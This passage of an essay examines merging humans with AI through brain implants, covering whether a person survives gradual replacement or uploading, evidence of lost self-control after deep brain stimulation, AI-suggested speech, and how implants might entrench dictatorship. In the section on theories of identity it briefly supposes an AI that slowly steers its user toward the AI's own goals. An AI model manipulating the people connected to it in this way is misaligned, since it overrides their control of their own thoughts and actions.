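The warehouse operator lost control of a robot but kept their own mind. In a closer merger, the machine would take part in the person's thinking. This raises the separate questions of whether the person who agreed to the merger still exists afterward, and whether whoever exists afterward controls what they think and do. The answers can differ. A man in a manic episode is still the same man, but he has little control over his thoughts and actions. A merger might instead replace him with a new person who does have that control.

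### Paying to end your own existence

The philosopher Susan Schneider makes the best-known argument that a merger could kill the person it was meant to improve. In an interview with Horgan, *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she imagines a shop called the Center for Mind Design, where one product gives customers a savant's mathematical ability and another the calm of a Zen master. The most ambitious product is a bundle called Merge, which takes five years to augment all the customer's mental functions and move them to the cloud.

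Schneider sees two ways the customer could die even if every product is medically safe. The first is that microchips may be unable to support consciousness, the felt quality of seeing a color or being in pain. *Mind design* says that replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would then leave what philosophers call a zombie, which behaves like the customer but feels nothing. The second is that chips may support consciousness, but a person may need a working brain to survive. Replacing too much of the brain would then kill that person and leave somebody else with their memories, which Schneider calls "brain drain". Futurism reports that she used the Financial Times to describe Musk's project as potential "suicide for the human mind".

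Unsettlingly, the purchase would look like a success, because the customer would do better at work and tell everyone how well they felt.

Schneider doesn't object to every implant. TNW (2019) quotes her as saying that a few chips "wouldn't have a dire impact", but that nobody can say whether the limit is 15 percent of the brain or 75 percent. Her argument that a merger might kill the person depends on two questions that philosophers have not settled.

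Schneider (2019), in *The Future of the Mind*, hopes experiments will settle whether chips can support consciousness. She suggests putting them in areas of the brain that underlie it. If people noticed no loss, that type of chip could probably support conscious experience. But a chip that did exactly what the tissue it replaced did would also send the usual signals to the areas that control speech, so the patient would report that everything felt normal whether it did or not. The test could therefore reveal that a chip doesn't support consciousness, but couldn't confirm that it does.

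### Replacing a brain one percent at a time

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He imagines surgeons replacing 1 percent of the brain of a man named Dave each month with silicon circuits that respond to every input as the old tissue did. After 100 months, no biological brain remains. Dave behaves throughout as he would have without the surgery and keeps saying that he is conscious.

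Dave's consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay. If it vanished suddenly, the surgeons could repeat the experiment with smaller and smaller parts, until the loss of a single neuron turned a fully conscious man into a zombie. If it faded, at some stage he would, for example, see in black and white while sincerely insisting that the colors were as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness would stay.

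The argument that he would still be Dave has a similar form. After one month he is surely still Dave, and in every later month he is the same person as in the month before. If a is b and b is c, then a is c, so the all-silicon Dave is Dave too. Anyone who denies this has to name the month in which he died. If the neurons were replaced one at a time, they would have to name the neuron whose replacement killed him, although people lose neurons all the time and survive.

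One objection is that the same reasoning would prove that a heap of sand reduced to one grain is still a heap. Perhaps survival comes in degrees, and the procedure kills Dave slowly. Chalmers replies that the brain's ordinary replacement of its matter would then be killing everyone slowly too. But the brain mostly replaces molecules, and most of its neurons last a lifetime, so replacing neurons with silicon ones has no everyday equivalent.

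Dave also differs from Merge's customers because his circuits copy the old tissue exactly, while theirs are supposed to be better. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete overhaul if each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. But going slowly doesn't protect a person if the changes all add up in one direction. If each monthly upgrade preserved 99 percent of whatever remained of a customer's original memories and character, about 55 percent would be left after the five years. At 95 percent a month, which might still seem harmless at the time, less than 5 percent would be left.

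### When the original is still there

Suppose a scanner copies Dave's brain into a computer without harming him. Chalmers calls the man BioDave and the copy DigiDave. BioDave will regard himself as the original and expect to keep his house and his friends. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave. This suggests that someone whose brain is destroyed during scanning dies rather than surviving as the copy.

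Some people who think uploading preserves the person reply with closest-continuer theories, which hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. DigiDave, the upload of Dave, would then be Dave only if the scan destroyed the original brain, so whether he is Dave would depend on what happened to a different body.

Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, uses an example with two computers to show an awkward consequence of theories that base personal identity on psychological continuity. If a person's mental states are uploaded to Computer 1 alone, these theories imply that the upload is that person. If the same states are also uploaded to Computer 2, the uploads cannot both be the person, because one is not the other, and neither has the better claim. So apparently neither upload is the person, although nothing about Computer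 1 has changed.

The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that what matters is whether someone in the future has the right psychological links to the person today, such as memories and intentions, not whether they are the same person. A second upload does not weaken the first upload's links to the original person.

Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that a person could survive uploading only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, which can exist in any number of copies. The leading theories of identity treat a mind as a particular thing, like one printed book. On those theories, uploading might produce an equally good copy of the mind, but it would not move the original into the computer.

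The table applies the main positions to three cases, assuming that silicon can be conscious.

| | Implant added to an intact brain | Slow replacement by exact duplicates | Copy, with the original still alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily continuity | The person survives | The person dies at some stage | The original is the person and the copy is somebody else |
| Psychological continuity | The person survives if memory and character carry on | The person survives | With two candidates, strictly neither is the person; closest-continuer theories choose the original |
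| Parfit | What matters continues | What matters continues | What matters continues in both |
| Chalmers | The person survives | The person very probably survives | Unsettled; for an optimist, the best answer is that the person survives as both |

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34 percent favored a psychological view of personal identity and 17 percent a biological one. The survey also asked about a teleporter that destroys a traveler and builds a duplicate from new matter; 38 percent said the traveler survives and 31 percent said the traveler dies. In the 2020 follow-up survey, about 54 percent said uploading is death and 28 percent said it is survival. A vote can't settle the question, but these results are a poor basis for telling the public that uploading is safe.

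This uncertainty should affect when people take the risk. Someone with 40 years left who put their chance of surviving an upload at 28 percent would need the upload to offer more than about 143 years of life to come out ahead on average. At the same odds, someone with a month left would need less than four months. Schneider reasons similarly. She is convinced that uploading would create only a double, but she told Horgan that she might gamble on brain chips if she were about to die of a tumor. A merger meant as protection against AI would need healthy people, who have the most to lose, to go first.

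### Musk's reply about the last five years

Musk admitted that a snapshot of a mind in an Optimus robot would not be exact, but added, "Are you the same person you were five years ago? No," according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the snapshot would be inexact. People forget most of what happens to them, and nobody thinks that forgetting a holiday makes someone a different person.

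However, "the same person" can mean someone with the same qualities or the same individual. Identical twins may share every quality, but they are two people, so killing one is still murder. A woman who has changed a great deal in five years is the same individual, so she still owes her mortgage. Musk shows with his question that people's qualities change, but Schneider worries about whether the merged person would be the same individual.

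Ordinary change over five years also leaves only one candidate for being the same person, because the earlier self doesn't go on living alongside the later one. If Musk were scanned and the robot woke up, the original man would still be there. He would still grow old and die, and it would not comfort him that he had already changed since 2020.

Musk could accept all this and say, with Parfit, that identity was never important. Weir argues that this reply would remove his reason for wanting the procedure. People want to upload because they want to be there themselves, but on Parfit's view they should not care whether the future person is them. They could still care about that person, but this concern is more modest and fades as the psychological links weaken, and a radically enhanced successor would have weak links to the person who paid for it. If identity is instead a deep, all-or-nothing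 fact, survival would be worth wanting, but identity might then require something like an indivisible soul. Copying a pattern of brain activity gives no assurance that a soul would follow.

### People who felt changed by stimulation

Experiments can partly answer whether people remain in charge, and the best evidence comes from deep brain stimulation. In *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 Australians with Parkinson's disease who had received it. Eight said they felt estranged from themselves to some degree afterward. All eight were among the 13 who had felt that the illness intruded on their lives, and the other five gave reports too unclear to classify. None of the four who had been at peace with their illness felt estranged. If estrangement were unrelated to how patients had felt about their illness, chance would produce a split this clean about one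 time in 19, so the pattern is suggestive but far from certain.

In one case, a woman developed mania and attempted suicide, and her children said they didn't recognize her. Another woman felt 15 years younger, tried to move a pool table, ruptured a disc in her back and spent two months in a wheelchair. After doctors turned up a third woman's stimulator, she set out to walk to her husband, who was days away on foot. "I wasn't me, and I knew I wasn't me," she said, but she could do nothing about it.

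Feeling at one with the device did not prevent this. One man who spoke of charging "myself" rather than the stimulator also said he felt he had lost his true self. These interviews suggest that a device can feel like part of its user, as Musk wants AI to feel, and still leave the user less in control.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, reviewed the research and found very little evidence that stable traits such as extraversion change. But most of the samples were small, and only one study was a randomized trial. Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can also alter personality, which makes the effect of the electrodes hard to isolate.

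The larger study by Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, is reassuring. They recruited 52 patients, each with a care partner, and asked every patient to name the three characteristics they most feared losing. Patients and partners rated these from 0 to 10 before the operation and again after 6 and 12 months. The average ratings rose, and most individuals' ratings stayed the same or went up.

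A smaller study found the opposite. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, patients and their relatives agreed that the patients had become less conscientious and more prone to negative emotions. But only 17 of the 32 participants had stimulators. The other 15 had pumps that deliver a drug, so electrodes in the brain can't explain all of the change.

These results can be reconciled if stimulation leaves most people much as they were, or restores abilities the disease had taken, while badly disturbing a few. Gilbert and colleagues themselves heard more often about lost strength returning than about decline. In *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, which followed six patients and five caregivers, the patients who benefited felt reconnected with who they had been before the illness. One participant in *Parkinson’s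 Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* cheerfully called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person.

A healthy customer would have no illness to recover from, so they would not get the most common benefit. These stimulators also deliver simple pulses aimed at movement. If pulses that carry no message can make someone buy a dress she would not normally wear, a device designed to influence thought could presumably do much more.

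### Whose words a speech implant speaks

Speech implants raise the question of control even though they don't write to the brain. Tech Times UK's *Brain Implant Helps ALS Patient Speak Again* (2026) describes Casey Harrell's implant, which he uses without researchers operating it. The implant speaks in a synthetic version of his former voice, which his daughter barely remembered. The words are his in the ordinary sense, because he tries to say each of them.

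Even here, software has some influence on the result. Suppose a man with ALS wants to talk about his coffin, and his brain signals favor "coffin" over "coffee" by 3 to 1. If the language model rates "coffee" 60 times as likely after "Let's talk about the", a decoder that combined the two would favor "coffee" by 20 to 1. Harrell's system seldom gets a word wrong, so such mistakes should be rare, but they will tend to turn unusual sentences into ordinary ones, which listeners are less likely to question.

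Neuralink has gone further by connecting its users to Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI business. Yeni Akit's *Yapmadıkları bir bu kalmıştı! İnsan beyni yapay zekaya bağlandı* (2026) covers a demonstration in which a participant gave Grok a command by imagining speech. Губайловский's *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли* reports that the man, who is in the VOICE study, set the AI agent a task, phoned his wife in a synthetic voice and entered text in apps without a keyboard. The command to Grok was his own, but whatever Grok then wrote or did was his only in the way that an assistant's work belongs to the boss.

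The line between the user's words and the machine's was less clear for an earlier user, Bradford Smith. Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive the implant. In 2025 MIT Technology Review described a program that listened to his conversations, used Grok to suggest replies and spoke the one he picked in a clone of his old voice. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses, Smith chose Grok's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots. He also had Grok draft some of his posts online, and said he was responsible for the content.

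The amount of information he supplied can't settle whether the joke was his. If the program offered four replies, choosing one took 2 bits. A 12-word reply contains about 60 bits, at about five bits a word, so the software would have supplied nearly all of it. But people who choose a printed birthday card supply even less, and they still mean every word.

A suggested reply counts as Smith's own words if he understands it, accepts responsibility for it and could have said something else without much more trouble. He met the first two conditions, but the third depends on the speed of the interface. If choosing a suggested reply takes two seconds and composing one takes 40, the conversation will have moved on before he finishes his own. He may then settle for a sentence that is only close to what he meant, and his friends will hear it in his voice. This is a good reason to want faster interfaces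 for people who cannot speak.

### Testing who is in charge

The same idea suggests three tests for any implant: whether the user on reflection endorses its influence, whether they can refuse it, and how they behave with the device off.

Endorsing a change means more than liking it. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* argues that asking patients whether they like a change gives only a superficial understanding, because their idea of who they are affects how they experience it. The woman with the pool table enjoyed feeling strong, but she might not have endorsed the overconfidence if someone had described it to her beforehand.

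The device may also alter the judgment a person uses to endorse the change. *Becoming more oneself?* describes a study by Pham and colleagues of 40 patients with Parkinson's disease, tested before surgery and three months after it. Relatives thought the patients had become worse at considering consequences, while the patients rated themselves as unchanged. *Losing Meaning* also reports that some patients assure their families that they have not changed. The relatives could be wrong, particularly if they had grown used to the patient being passive.

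People without implants are unreliable judges too. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked volunteers to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. The volunteers detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many explained why they preferred a face they had not picked. A user who approves a sentence after hearing it may likewise be endorsing words they did not choose. Doctors should therefore record a person's values before the operation, as Merner and colleagues did with the three feared losses, and also ask people who know the patient.

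The power to refuse is easier to measure. Researchers could ask a user to reject an AI's suggestion at unpredictable moments and record how often and how quickly the user succeeds. They could also insert replies that contradict the user's known opinions and count how many the user fails to stop. A user could be aware of the influence and still fail these tests, since the woman who set off to find her husband knew exactly what was wrong with her and could not stop.

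Turning the device off lets doctors consult the person without its influence. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described the Dutch case of a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. He could move when his stimulator was on, but it made him manic, and medication did not control the mania. With it off, he was rational but confined to bed. His doctors turned it off, judged him competent to decide and asked him what he wanted. He chose to live with the stimulator on, in a psychiatric hospital. By this test he governed his own life, even though he was often not in control for the rest of it.

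The test has limits, because a user may agree to anything to relieve their symptoms, and someone who relied on a machine for planning might be unable to weigh the decision without it. The test also becomes useless as a merger gets closer. By the 75th month of Dave's surgery, for example, turning off the silicon would leave nobody able to answer.

### What holds on every theory of identity

None of these tests requires a theory of identity. The person who now has Dave's memories can be manipulated or left unable to refuse, whether that person is Dave or somebody else who replaced him when he died in month 60. An AI that slowly steered its user toward the AI's own goals would do the same harm in either case. Under every theory in the table, a person also survives an ordinary implant that leaves the brain intact, and the original who is still alive after a copy has left in a robot is no better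 off.

Deciding whether a person would survive slow replacement or a destructive scan of their brain requires a theory of identity. Anyone who recommends these procedures as protection for people alive today is relying on a disputed theory. Someone who only wants beings with human values to exist in the future doesn't need such a theory, but they are no longer offering to save people alive today.

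A gradual merger might give more reason to think the person survives, but it might also keep the person from noticing a loss of control. Chalmers considers gradual uploading the safest kind because each stage leads into the next. But the woman whose doctors had turned up her stimulator recognized the change because it was sudden, and she contrasted it with drugs, which "creep up on you".

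## Reading and altering minds: surveillance, control and lasting dictatorship

If a stimulator can change its user's judgment by accident, a government might learn to do so on purpose. A government that controlled such devices in most of its people might never lose power. Many writers count a lasting dictatorship as an existential catastrophe even if it kills nobody, because it would permanently end humanity's chance of a better future. This danger applies directly to merging as a defense against AI, because under that plan a large share of the population would willingly have devices installed that read from and write to the brain.

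### Why dictatorships have ended so far

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked how likely the world is to end up under a lasting totalitarian government, one that tries to control every part of its subjects' lives. The record so far is mildly comforting. Hitler's government lasted less than thirteen years. Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives.

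In excerpts at Econlib (2005), an economics website, Caplan wondered whether such governments are short-lived by nature or whether the world was lucky. He focused on succession, because rulers die and the next leader may not believe in the system. A regime could try to keep its future leaders away from freer and richer countries, but it would then fall dangerously far behind them. Caplan therefore feared any technology that helps with succession, and any movement toward a world government, which would have no free neighbors.

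Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also quotes his conditional estimates, which are 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall and 25 percent if it falls to one. Caplan wrote at Econlib (2008) that he did not lose sleep over this, but he warned that exaggerated fears of other disasters could become the excuse for a world government. Buterin has a similar fear about any organization powerful enough to control AI.

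### How brain interfaces might make a dictatorship permanent

In 2020 Jack Rafferty, who runs a charity in London, argued that brain interfaces could remove the weaknesses Caplan had described. The journal version, Rafferty (2021), begins with mind reading. Ordinary surveillance records what people do and say, so a careful official who despises the regime can hide it for decades. An implant that linked the official's emotions to their thoughts about the leader would expose them before they told anyone.

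Rafferty considers altering minds a greater threat than reading them. A state could punish disloyal thoughts with pain or fear as they occurred, reward loyal ones, or dampen anger so that rebellion never began. It could put implants in captured rebels and have them lead its forces to their friends. Crackdowns on peaceful protesters often turn the public against a government, but a state that could adjust people's feelings could avoid that backlash.

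Caplan thought free neighboring countries were a major protection against lasting totalitarianism. Rafferty replies that a single country could stay totalitarian indefinitely, because people whose devices keep them loyal would not be tempted by life abroad and nuclear weapons would deter invasion. Free countries would still occasionally become dictatorships, as they do today, but they would never recover, so eventually every country would be a dictatorship.

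The speed of this process depends on how often free countries fall. Suppose five of ten major powers are already dictatorships with the technology, and each of the other five has a 1 percent chance a year of becoming one. If they fall independently and none recovers, the chance that all five have fallen after a century is about 10 percent. At half a percent a year, it is about 1 percent. The process also requires recovery to be practically impossible. If free countries had a 0.5 percent chance of falling each year and dictatorships had a 0.1 percent chance of ending, about one country in six would be free in the long run.

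The argument is weakest on succession. Reading minds would catch an official who already disbelieved, but not a ruler who changed his mind after taking power, because nobody above him would be left to check. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the Soviet party, and the country collapsed a few years after he took charge. A ruler could condition an heir to be loyal, but somebody has to operate the equipment, and that person could use it on the ruler or the heir. Members of the inner circle can still quarrel and plot unless they alter their own minds too, but doing so may leave them unable to notice their mistakes while rivals abroad keep improving.

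Carl Shulman questioned whether brain links would make only dictatorships more stable. A free country could use the same devices to check that its soldiers meant their oath to the constitution, which would make a coup harder.

### The estimate and its five factors

Rafferty's 2020 version put numbers on the argument by multiplying five probabilities for the next 100 years:

risk = D × E × S × R × L

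D is the chance that sufficiently capable interfaces are developed and become popular. E is the chance that at least one government uses them to control a large part of its population, roughly a fifth or more. S is the chance that such rule spreads worldwide, either under a single dictatorship or because every major power has become a dictatorship. R is the chance that this rule reaches practically everyone, and L is the chance that it lasts until humanity and its descendants die out.

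low version: 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.0085, or 0.85 percent

higher version: 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.054, or 5.4 percent

Rafferty called the low version conservative and compared it with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 0.1 percent for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the same period. The journal version leaves the numbers out.

The table starts from the low version and changes one factor at a time. The doubtful values illustrate what a skeptic might choose.

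| Factor | Low version | Higher version | Total with only this factor raised | Doubtful value | Total with only this factor lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development (D) | 70% | 85% | 1.03% | 20% | 0.24% |
| Use for control (E) | 30% | 70% | 1.98% | 10% | 0.28% |
| Global spread (S) | 5% | 10% | 1.70% | 1% | 0.17% |
| Total reach (R) | 90% | 95% | 0.90% | 50% | 0.47% |
| Indefinite survival (L) | 90% | 95% | 0.90% | 20% | 0.19% |

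Most of the gap between Rafferty's two versions comes from two factors, use for control and global spread. Changing any one factor to its doubtful value does not bring the total below Ord's figure for nuclear war. Changing all five lowers the total to 0.002 percent, or one in 50,000, more than 400 times lower than the low version. Rafferty was highly confident of being right to within a factor of 100 and accepted that a larger error would be a reasonable case for ignoring the risk.

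Indefinite survival is the hardest factor to believe. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting even 10,000 years, a regime would need an average risk of collapse of about one in 95,000 a year. No government has come anywhere near that reliability. A world in which only loyal thoughts were possible might be extremely stable, but the regime would still have to survive natural disasters, accidents with its own technology and, if there were several dictatorships, wars between them.

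### Whether the factors are independent

The factors can be multiplied even if they are not independent, as long as each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true. It is easy to forget this and estimate each in isolation. How well the technology works affects nearly all of them. Suppose interfaces are equally likely to control people well or badly. If they work well, use for control is 50 percent likely and global spread 9 percent. If they work badly, the figures are 10 percent and 1 percent. The averages are still Rafferty's 30 and 5 percent, but the overall probability rises from 0.85 to 1.3 percent because the conditions that favor a dictator tend to occur together.

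Timing lowers the risk, however, because a technology that arrives in 2090 counts fully toward the 70 percent estimate for development but leaves few years for global spread. In the example with ten major powers, if the devices arrived halfway through the century and each free country then had a 1 percent chance of falling each year, the chance that all five free countries had fallen by the end of the century would be about 1 percent instead of 10 percent. The first dictatorship to control its people through implants would also alarm other countries, which might ban the devices or secure them better.

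### Added risk or total risk

Caplan's 5 percent, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5 percent a century. Rafferty concluded that brain interfaces would almost double the risk of global totalitarianism. That is true if 0.85 percent is the new total, since it is 1.7 times 0.5 percent. But the five factors cover only dictatorships that rule through brain interfaces, and a total would also have to include those that use ordinary police, cameras and AI.

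If the 0.85 percent came entirely on top of Caplan's figure, the total would be 1.35 percent, 2.7 times as high as before. This probably overstates the risk, because some of the dictatorships in Rafferty's estimate would have taken over the world without implants and so add nothing to it. If this were true of half of them, the added risk would be about 0.43 percent. Caplan also mentioned brain scanning as a help to dictators, so his 5 percent already includes some of the danger.

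The two estimates are also of different events. Caplan's is of a single world government that lasts at least a thousand years, while Rafferty's can include several dictatorships but requires them to last forever. Caplan also never said that the risk was the same in every century. The comparison supports the modest conclusion that anyone who accepts Rafferty's inputs should consider implants a large part of the danger from dictatorship this century.

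### The forecasts behind the first factor

Rafferty based the 70 percent estimate for development partly on a survey of researchers at a 2010 conference in Asilomar, California. Of those who answered, 86 percent expected brain interfaces for healthy users to be on the market within ten years, and 64 percent expected the same of brain-controlled prostheses. Only 1.4 percent thought devices for healthy users would never be marketable.

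The first forecast came true, in a sense. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* (Burwell, Sample and Racine, 2017) noted that companies were already marketing interfaces for gaming. But a gaming headset cannot read its wearer's opinions, let alone change them. Prostheses have been slower to arrive. Rafferty acknowledged in 2020 that they were not yet on sale, and in December 2026 the implants from Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics were all still in trials. The researchers were right about simple products but too optimistic about difficult ones, and a device that let a dictator read or change people's opinions would be very difficult to build.

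*A Review of Brain-Computer Interface Games and an Opinion Survey* notes that most of the researchers were probably engineers and cautions that their interests may differ a good deal from those of users. Engineers know what they can build but have no special knowledge of whether millions of people will want it.

Rafferty also reasoned that capable interfaces should be easier to develop than AI with general human abilities, which experts in a 2011 survey gave a 50 percent chance by 2100. Shulman disagreed at the time because experiments on living brains are slow and difficult. Progress since then supports Shulman's view. AI can now do a day or more of a skilled programmer's work, while the leading implants in trials still only read brain activity. The 70 percent estimate could still be right for a whole century, but powerful AI will probably arrive first and change what dictators can do before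 capable interfaces exist.

### What decoders can read from private thought

*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a person's silent speech an implant can pick up. The four participants had lost most or all of their speech to ALS or a stroke and had electrodes in the motor cortex. Words they said silently to themselves produced much the same patterns of brain activity as words they tried to say aloud, but the patterns were weaker.

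Three of the participants then imagined whole sentences while a computer decoded them in real time. The computer got between 14 and 33 percent of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words, and between 26 and 54 percent wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000, which two participants tried. Even at 26 percent, a ten-word sentence would be entirely correct only about one time in 20 if the errors were independent. All three participants were trying to help, and the decoder had been trained on recordings of each person speaking on cue.

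A dictator would care more about thoughts that people had not agreed to share, and Kunz and colleagues also tested whether they could decode these. One participant memorized a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. Nobody told her to use words, but the researchers could decode the directions from her brain signals, apparently because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. They could not decode the same movements when she memorized a drawing of lines instead. Two other participants counted colored shapes on a screen, and the numbers in the decoder's output tended to rise as they counted.

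Open-ended thought was much harder to decode. When participants thought about a favorite film quote, the decoder produced more words than when they cleared their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish. The electrodes were also in an area that controls speech, and a person can despise a government without putting that feeling into words. Better hardware may eventually recover whole private sentences, but that would still be different from finding out what a person believes.

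The researchers also tested two ways to protect privacy. In the first, they trained a decoder of attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence. This worked well on recorded data, but they had not yet tried it live. In the second, a decoder of inner speech stayed locked until the user silently said a keyword. In live tests with one participant, it correctly detected the keyword or its absence 98.75 percent of the time, which would be 79 of 80 trials. These methods stop a device from revealing what its user meant to keep private, but they don't protect against a government that controls the software, because it could remove them.

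People might be able to hide their inner speech from a brain implant by thinking quietly. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, had eight people in a brain scanner repeat syllables in their heads, softly or loudly. Louder inner speech came with more brain activity. If implants pick up the same difference, quiet inner speech would give a decoder less activity to decode.

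Decoding from outside the head depends even more on cooperation. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used fMRI to recover the gist of stories that people heard or imagined. Each person had first spent about 16 hours in the scanner to train the decoder. A decoder trained on other people did little better than chance, and participants could block one trained on them by counting in sevens or naming animals in their heads. Tang and Huth have since cut the training to about an hour, but the person still has to lie motionless and pay attention. Meta's typing decoder also needed volunteers to type for ten hours.

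Interrogation is a nearer danger. Rafferty cites a 2018 experiment in which a consumer headset detected that people had seen a face before, even when they did not consciously remember it. An interrogator with such a device could show a prisoner photographs of suspected friends and might learn which ones the prisoner recognized, without needing to read the prisoner's thoughts.

Errors would not necessarily stop a dictator either. Suppose 1 percent of a population are dissidents and a scanner is right 95 percent of the time about both dissidents and loyal people. It would wrongly accuse about five loyal people for every dissident it caught, so a court that cared about justice could not use it. Stalin's police arrested huge numbers of innocent people, and the resulting fear helped keep everyone else quiet. An inaccurate scanner could have a similar effect if the public believed in it, although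 loyal citizens who kept getting arrested would have less reason to stay loyal.

### What stimulation can and cannot do to beliefs

Brain stimulation can change mood drastically. In 1999 Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues in Paris described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression who became deeply depressed within seconds when current reached one contact of her electrode. She wept and said she no longer wanted to live, so the current briefly changed what she thought about her life as well as how she felt. The depression disappeared less than 90 seconds after the doctors turned the current off.

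This is still far from choosing someone's political opinions. The doctors found the effect by accident while looking for a spot that would relieve her symptoms. It changed her whole mood and lasted about as long as the current. To make her love a particular ruler, a device would have to recognize when she was thinking about him and stimulate her brain only then, over and over. Rafferty relies on research in which stimulation rewarded or discouraged behavior, but the key experiments were on mice, which learned to prefer or avoid a place.

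Stimulation from outside the head can slightly shift some reported beliefs. In a 2015 study, Colin Holbrook and colleagues reminded people of death and asked about their religious beliefs. Those who had received magnetic pulses to part of the frontal cortex expressed about a third less belief than those who had received weak sham pulses. But the pulses only weakened a common response to the reminder and did not create a new belief, and the study did not show that the change lasted.

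A specific belief would be harder to write into a brain, partly because each brain has its own code for ideas, as Bostrom pointed out. A belief is also tied to the person's other knowledge. A citizen whose device made her feel warmth toward the president would still remember that his police had arrested her brother. She might explain the feeling away or gradually change her mind to fit it. Nobody has tested which would happen over years of stimulation, and this may be the most important unknown in the argument.

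A government could settle for obedience, since pain is far easier to produce than belief. People who know that a device will hurt them for resisting will mostly comply. Punishing thoughts is less practical than punishing actions, because trying not to think of something tends to bring it to mind. In a 1987 study by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, volunteers told not to think about a white bear thought about it more than once a minute. A device that punished every disloyal thought would hurt frightened loyalists as well as rebels, and some people might learn to think about resistance in ways it failed to detect. Police states already get a good deal of obedience without implants, by punishing actions.

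### Companies and intruders

Employers could also misuse access to people's brains. Magzter's *Who Owns Your Brain Data?* covers warnings by the legal scholar Nita Farahany. It reports that China's state electric grid company requires tens of thousands of workers to wear helmets that measure brain waves to detect fatigue and other mental states. Mining and trucking firms use similar technology from SmartCap, an Australian company. Checking whether a truck driver is falling asleep could save lives. However, workers cannot easily refuse the monitoring, and an employer that already collects the signals only has to change the software to look for something else, such as boredom or anger.

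A company that makes implants has a commercial reason to keep its users' brain recordings, because they improve its decoders. A government could then demand them, as governments already do with phone records. Rafferty expects privacy law to lag behind. A company could also pressure users more directly than a phone maker can, by raising the price of a subscription that someone needs in order to speak. If the device can write to the brain, even an honest company would have to guard against its own AI influencing the people connected to it, a risk that niplav fears.

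Intruders could steal information or interfere with how a device works. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed people pictures of things such as bank cards and numbers, and recorded their brain responses with a cheap gaming headset. Responses to familiar items reduced the uncertainty about private details by roughly 15 to 40 percent compared with guessing. The leak was small, but the headset was not designed for this purpose, and an implant records far more.

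Medical implants have had security flaws for years. In 2017 the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States because an intruder nearby could have changed their settings. The agency knew of no patients who had been harmed. Patients received the update wirelessly at a clinic, without surgery. Brain implants also need wireless updates so that their makers can fix mistakes, but anyone who took over the update system could change every implant of that model. An intruder who took over a device that only reads brain activity could spy on its user or send false commands to a computer or robotic arm. If the device also stimulated the brain, the intruder might be able to cause pain, alter the user's mood or switch off a treatment.

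Someone who hacks into implants is less likely than a government to create a lasting dictatorship, since the victims can call the police and the manufacturer can fix the flaw. The risk grows if the hacker works for another state, or if the manufacturer and the government work together. Rafferty expects countries to distrust foreign implants and build their own, which would protect them from foreign spies but leave each population dependent on manufacturers that its own government can pressure.

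### Surveillance without implants

A dictator may not need mind reading or brain implants to stay in power permanently. 80,000 Hours describes how advanced AI could deal with each of the usual causes of a dictatorship's fall. It could give one country an overwhelming military advantage, detect resistance before it became organized, and keep pursuing a dead ruler's goals. Autonomous weapons would also remove the need for soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a permanent dictatorship at about 0.3 percent over roughly the next century. That estimate multiplies a 25 percent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 percent chance that somebody tries, and a 5 percent chance that they succeed.

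Cameras, phones and AI that reads messages are already in mass use, and police can use them to monitor more people at little extra cost. If such surveillance is enough to make a dictatorship permanent, implants would add almost nothing to the risk. They would matter most if ordinary surveillance was nearly enough but still missed officials who hid their doubts well. The objection is therefore a reason to lower estimates of the risk from merging, but not of the risk of lasting dictatorship in general.

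Mass implantation would also be very difficult. Implants of this kind require neurosurgery, with all its risks (Williams, Layard Horsfall and colleagues, 2022, *Neurosurgical Team Acceptability of Brain–Computer Interfaces*). If a surgical robot could do eight operations a day, 300 days a year, a country of 100 million people with 1,000 of these robots would need more than eight years to implant a fifth of its population. It would also need surgical teams willing to operate on people who did not consent, and technicians to adjust millions of decoders for users who were trying to make them fail.

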